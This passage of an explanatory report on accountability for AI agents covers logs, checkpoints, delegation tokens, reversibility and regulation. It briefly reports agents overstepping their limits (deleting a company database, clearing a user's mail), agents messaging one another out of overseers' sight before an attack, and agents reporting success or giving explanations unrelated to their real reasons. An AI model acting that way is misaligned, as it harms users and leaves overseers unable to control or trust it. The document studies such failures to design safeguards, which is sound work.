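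Designers can reduce this risk by showing people things they can check. An agent that reports "I moved 612 messages, 14 of them from customers" gives the inbox's owner a reason to open those 14, whereas "I tidied your inbox" encourages the owner to trust the agent without checking. Winfield and colleagues hope that explanations will calibrate people's confidence, raising it only when a system deserves it. To find out whether an explanation does this, developers would have to test it on cases where the agent is wrong, because asking users whether they found it helpful would not show whether their confidence was deserved.

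Records also expose the people who use agents. The log that Ezell and colleagues recommend includes what users typed, with times and locations. An employer could use it to see when someone started work, what they needed help with and how quickly they approved each request. Agent identifiers raise the same concern. Flanagan (2026) asked what identifying agents implies for the people they act for in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of internet engineers in November 2026.

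The usual response is to limit who sees the record and for how long. Ezell and colleagues suggest replacing names with anonymous identifiers, redacting incident reports, and releasing fuller logs only to investigators who ask. These measures protect workers from outsiders better than from their employer, who often holds the original record. A company could reassure its staff more by letting someone else control access, or by agreeing in advance that managers won't use agents' logs to judge performance.

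The last objection is that even a complete log provides no control if nobody reads it. Uber had a camera on its test driver and seldom looked at the footage. OpenAI had signs in May that its agents were leaving one another messages, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It isn't realistic for people to read everything themselves, since the investigators of that attack needed AI models to get through about 1,300 transcripts.

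Logs have some value even if nobody reads them at the time. Investigators read flight recorders after an accident, too late to help that aircraft, but Winfield and colleagues credit air accident investigation with much of the safety of later flights. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes that complete logs have also revealed unexpected behaviour that didn't show up in agents' overall test scores. And software can monitor a log continuously and alert an operator when something looks wrong.

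An alert helps only if the person who gets it can act on it. Summer Yue could read her agent's commands as it cleared out her mail, but she had to run to her computer to stop it.

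## Accountability: limits, checks, repair and the right to object

Someone harmed by an agent gets little help from seeing what it did if nobody has to respond. The customer whose complaint went into the wrong folder needs a person at the repair shop who must explain what happened, and a way to get the mistake corrected.

### Answering to someone who can judge

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, set out what accountability involves while asking who holds European institutions to account. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, and it usually has three stages:

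1. The actor has to tell the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explain and justify it.
2. The forum can question the actor, both about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences might be a fine, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anyone, but a parliament can act on what they find. Bovens still insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

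A log covers at most part of the first stage. It can show that an agent cancelled a booking, but it doesn't justify letting an agent cancel bookings or give anyone the right to ask for a justification. Dignum's principle that a system should be able to explain and justify its decisions requires more than a log, but it doesn't specify who may judge the explanation or what happens if it is bad.

Ars Technica was accountable in Bovens's sense for publishing invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh, because it could face a consequence, the loss of its readers' trust. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun may have disclosed just as much, but was not accountable in this sense because anonymity shielded them from such consequences.

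Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which also includes orders and incentives that people give beforehand. Accountability concerns what someone has already done. It can still prevent harm, because people who expect to face questions tend to adjust their conduct.

### One booking, seven stages

In *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), accountability for a single action depends on seven stages, which begin before the agent acts and end after someone objects. For example, the owner of a repair shop tells her agent to fit in an urgent job on Thursday morning. The shop's only ramp is taken, so the agent cancels another customer's brake repair and offers a date nine days later.

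| Stage | What people need to know | How it could break at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, affecting whom, and until when? | The owner gave the agent access to her calendar but never said whether it could cancel other people's bookings. |
| Action | Which step had the important effect? | The agent reports that it has "rearranged Thursday" and doesn't mention a cancellation. |
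| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect, and who can see it? | The log records the cancellation but not the instruction that led to it. |
| Checkpoint | What pauses the agent before that step, and who can refuse? | The agent asks "Shall I proceed?" without naming the customer, or asks after sending the cancellation. |
| Validation | Who or what checks the result, with what evidence, and can the check stop the action? | The same model looks at the calendar, finds no clashes and reports success. |
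| Recovery | What can people undo or make up for, and by when? | The owner notices when the other vehicle is already on the ramp. |
| Contestation | Who may object, who reviews the objection, and what remedy is available? | The customer gets an automatic message with no reference number and no way to reach a person. |

The shop could have controls at nearly every stage and still fail this customer if those controls don't all apply to the same action. An agent that asks before deleting files may not ask before cancelling appointments. A backup can restore the old calendar entry, but it can't recover the time the customer took off work that morning. A good complaints procedure doesn't help a customer who can't show which decision the complaint is about.

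Validation is the easiest stage to get wrong while appearing to do it. If the same model checks its decision against the same calendar, it is likely to miss whatever it missed the first time. Even a simple rule that flags any cancelled brake repair would be a better check, because it uses different information.

Shi and DiFranzo would reserve people's attention for actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or likely to affect someone other than the user. They don't want agents to stop seven times for every action, and looking up a free slot needs no approval. They would require stronger checks before an action when repair is less likely to work.

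### What 63 public sources describe

Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public sources on AI agents to see how clearly each described such controls. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Control | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools an agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
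| Where checkpoints come | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Whether the checker is independent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| How people can contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three of the rows add up to 62 because the question didn't apply to one source. The "partial" column is so large because most sources mentioned human review, rollback or feedback but seldom gave the details that would matter in a dispute, such as whether the review came before or after the action. Thirty sources clearly described effects on third parties, but only one clearly described how anyone could contest an action, and it was about AI design in general rather than a working agent.

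These figures measure only what the public can read, so they can't show whether the controls exist. A company may have an excellent complaints procedure that its technical documents don't mention, and a paper about how well an agent writes code has little reason to discuss complaints. The method also favours the first row, because Shi and DiFranzo included a source only if it described at least one mechanism through which an agent acts. One person did the main coding, and nobody independently checked it. The 17 sources that weren't research papers followed the same pattern, however, with clear traces in nine, clear checkpoints in one and clear recovery in none. Someone choosing an agent from public information would therefore find it much easier to learn what the agent can do than how to reverse its actions.

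### Authority that is narrow and expires

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do, but the instruction can be lost, as Summer Yue's was when the software shortened the conversation. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that natural-language instructions are too ambiguous, and too easy for an attacker to override, to be the only limit. They want ordinary software to enforce limits that the model can't change.

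Their proposal builds on the systems that already let people give a calendar app access to their email account. It uses three digital tokens:

1. An identity token shows who the user is.
2. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. A delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how the user can withdraw it sooner.

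A website can check all three before it lets the agent do anything. If someone wants an agent to buy a flight, the booking site can store their card and refuse any payment over their budget, even if the agent gets the budget wrong. They then don't need to put their card number in a message and ask the agent to stick to the budget.

If the token at PocketOS had covered only web domains, the agent's command would have failed. PocketOS wouldn't have needed to predict that an agent would try to delete its database, because the token would have blocked every action outside its purpose.

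This works best for limits on *resources*, such as files, accounts and money, because software can list them. Limits on *tasks* are harder to enforce. Software can easily make a folder read-only, but it can't easily tell whether an agent has rearranged Thursday's schedule sensibly. The shop's agent needs permission to edit the calendar, and that permission also lets it cancel the wrong booking. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user reviews and corrects before they take effect.

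Narrow authority causes little delay while the agent stays within it. When the agent reaches a limit that was set too low, it has to wait for a person to raise the limit, and permissions that expire quickly need renewing more often. Narrow authority needs the most attention at the beginning, when someone has to write the rules or check a translation of them. The lists of rules can become long, and they go out of date as the work changes. Users can shorten them by telling the agent to ask about anything the rules don't cover, but that brings back the requests that people tend to approve without much thought.

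Companies also need to agree on a common system. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft internet specification from July, separate standards covered parts of the problem, but no specification had yet combined them into a single system for agents.

### Stopping before what nobody can undo

Checkpoints are most useful just before an irreversible action, but it can be hard to tell which actions those are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing something exactly:

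- Somebody has a complete record of how things were before.
- The user can restore that state without needing anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could recover its database. A cancelled booking fails the third condition as soon as the customer reads the message. The owner can still apologise and offer the slot back, which compensates for the mistake but doesn't undo it.

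Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can reverse. They put 62% in the first class and 21% in the last, but these are draft ratings that people can reasonably dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 of the others moved to a class whose effects are harder to undo. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider might have seen the change.

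They then worked out where a checkpoint based on these classes would have interrupted 2,158 recorded runs of an older model. It would have asked for approval about 1.57 times in each of the 1,209 harmless runs, on average. If the shop owner delegated 20 similar tasks a day, she would get about 31 requests. If she took ten minutes to answer each one, the average task would spend about 16 minutes waiting for her.

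A much cruder rule, which required approval before the agent changed anything, would have interrupted the harmless runs almost exactly as often, so sorting actions by how reversible they are didn't save any attention in this test. It did help to catch attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and their checkpoint would have paused the agent for approval in all of them, compared with 18 under the cruder rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of private data. The approval requests were hypothetical and nobody responded to them, so the test doesn't measure how many attacks a tired user would have approved.

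Designers can reduce the need for checkpoints by making more actions reversible. An agent can move files to a bin, save emails as drafts or hold a cancellation for an hour before sending it. Railway's 48-hour recovery period makes deletions reversible. People then don't have to approve each action beforehand, but someone has to notice a mistake while it can still be undone. Holding a cancellation for an hour also gives the customer an hour less to make other plans.

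Undoing an action can cause further damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made after the copy was saved. Merging the old and new versions kept later changes to other paragraphs but left conflicting changes unresolved. A database restored to its exact state before the agent's action could likewise be missing an entry that a colleague added afterwards.

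*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the control that requires the most from the software running an agent. The software has to save the agent's earlier state and find a way to counteract every later action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that marks the steps it can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial repair for a complete one.

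### What governments require

The EU AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties, mostly for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 26 gives organisations using such systems five main duties: to follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, check the quality of the data they put in, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. These rules would probably cover an agent that scores loan applicants but not one that books car repairs.

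Most of these are duties to take care. An organisation must have a monitoring system, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will be harmed. The duty to suspend is stricter, and applies as soon as the organisation has reason to think there may be a risk. Reed and colleagues worry that the other duties could become a box-ticking exercise, because a regulator can easily confirm that a company keeps logs without finding out whether they make anyone safer.

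The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

However, organisations are already responsible for their systems under other laws. The Dutch tax authority used automated scoring that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, holding that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

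In late 2026, other governments made non-binding statements about human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) reports that Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

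China and the United States have committed to less. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

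Statements like these can lead to laws or treaties, and they may embarrass a government that does the opposite. But they don't give anyone harmed by an agent a forum to complain to, and no court can fine a company for ignoring them.

### Rules that assume people can see ahead

Reed and colleagues question whether rules such as those in the AI Act can work for agents at all. Regulators usually expect an organisation to identify the risks of its activities, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. This assumes that people can roughly predict what will go wrong and explain it afterwards, both of which are harder when an agent chooses its own methods.

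The relevant knowledge is also spread across several companies. A developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the business that uses it may never hear about those weaknesses. Companies in between adapt the model and can add risks that neither the developer nor the business knows about. Regulators then hold the business responsible, although it may have had no way to find out about the danger.

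Present rules may discourage businesses from looking for problems with their agents. Close monitoring gives a company evidence that it knew about a problem, whereas it could plead ignorance if it had barely looked. If that evidence tends to arrive too late to prevent harm but can still prove fault, a company may prefer not to have it.

This objection is close to the argument for a responsibility gap, and the same reply applies, that people can often foresee the general kind of harm. Some safeguards need even less foresight. A spending limit works whether the agent overspends because of a bug, an attack or a misunderstanding, and a recovery period helps with mistakes that nobody imagined. Reed and colleagues accept that organisations should restrict agents by technical means, because reviewing the agents' decisions afterwards isn't enough. The objection is therefore strongest against rules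 that require a complete list of risks in advance.

They also suggest requiring developers and suppliers to share more of what they know. Regulators would monitor systems while they run, probably with the help of AI. Until better measures exist, regulators could require an agent to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Businesses already accept that an employee might go rogue, and they would accept a similar risk from an agent.

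That standard is easy to understand but may be too lenient for agents that work at scale. A clerk who handles 50 bookings a day and mishandles one in a hundred harms a customer about every other day. An agent with the same error rate that handles 5,000 a day would harm about 50 customers daily and still meet the standard.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

If AI systems supervise other AI systems, they might also help hold one another to account. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose agents that keep the records they would need to explain their decisions, and that answer questions about those decisions and change how they work as a result. Such agents could also decide when to demand an explanation from another agent, and judge the answer.

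They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, takes a detour and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and injured people get worse. A human operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour for all the robots and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies.

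The operator learns much more from this exchange than from a list of the robot's movements, because the questions uncover a faulty rule that somebody can fix. But getting useful answers is easy in the story because the robots follow explicit rules and report them truthfully. An agent built on a language model may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it acted. Cranefield and Oren also leave many questions open, including what an agent should record, how it should select from those records when someone asks, and how to stop it from blaming every failure on bad luck. In their example only people demand explanations, so it doesn't show how well one agent could judge another.

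An agent that answers for itself could also end up answering in place of the people behind it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes how this can happen with human staff. A personnel officer relies on software to rank job applicants because managers encourage it and leave no time for anything else, and nobody has explained the software's limits to the officer. If a rejected applicant complains, the officer has to answer, while the managers and the software's developer, who may be more responsible, don't. Replacing the officer with a fluent agent would make it even less likely that the complaint reaches the managers.

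Cranefield and Oren set aside how organisations answer for the AI they develop and deploy, so they don't address this worry. It matters for the remedies they survey, which include correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim and making sure the problem doesn't recur. The shop's agent could rebook the customer and perhaps follow a new rule in future, but compensation and punishment need a person or a company.

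Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with an organisation in which many people contributed to a failure. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, start with the person at the top, or assess each individual's part. In any of these, a forum could use an agent's account as evidence without holding the agent accountable. In a similar case later in the earthquake story, several drones stop working, and a supervisor traces the failures to the human operator, who had postponed their maintenance without consulting a technician.
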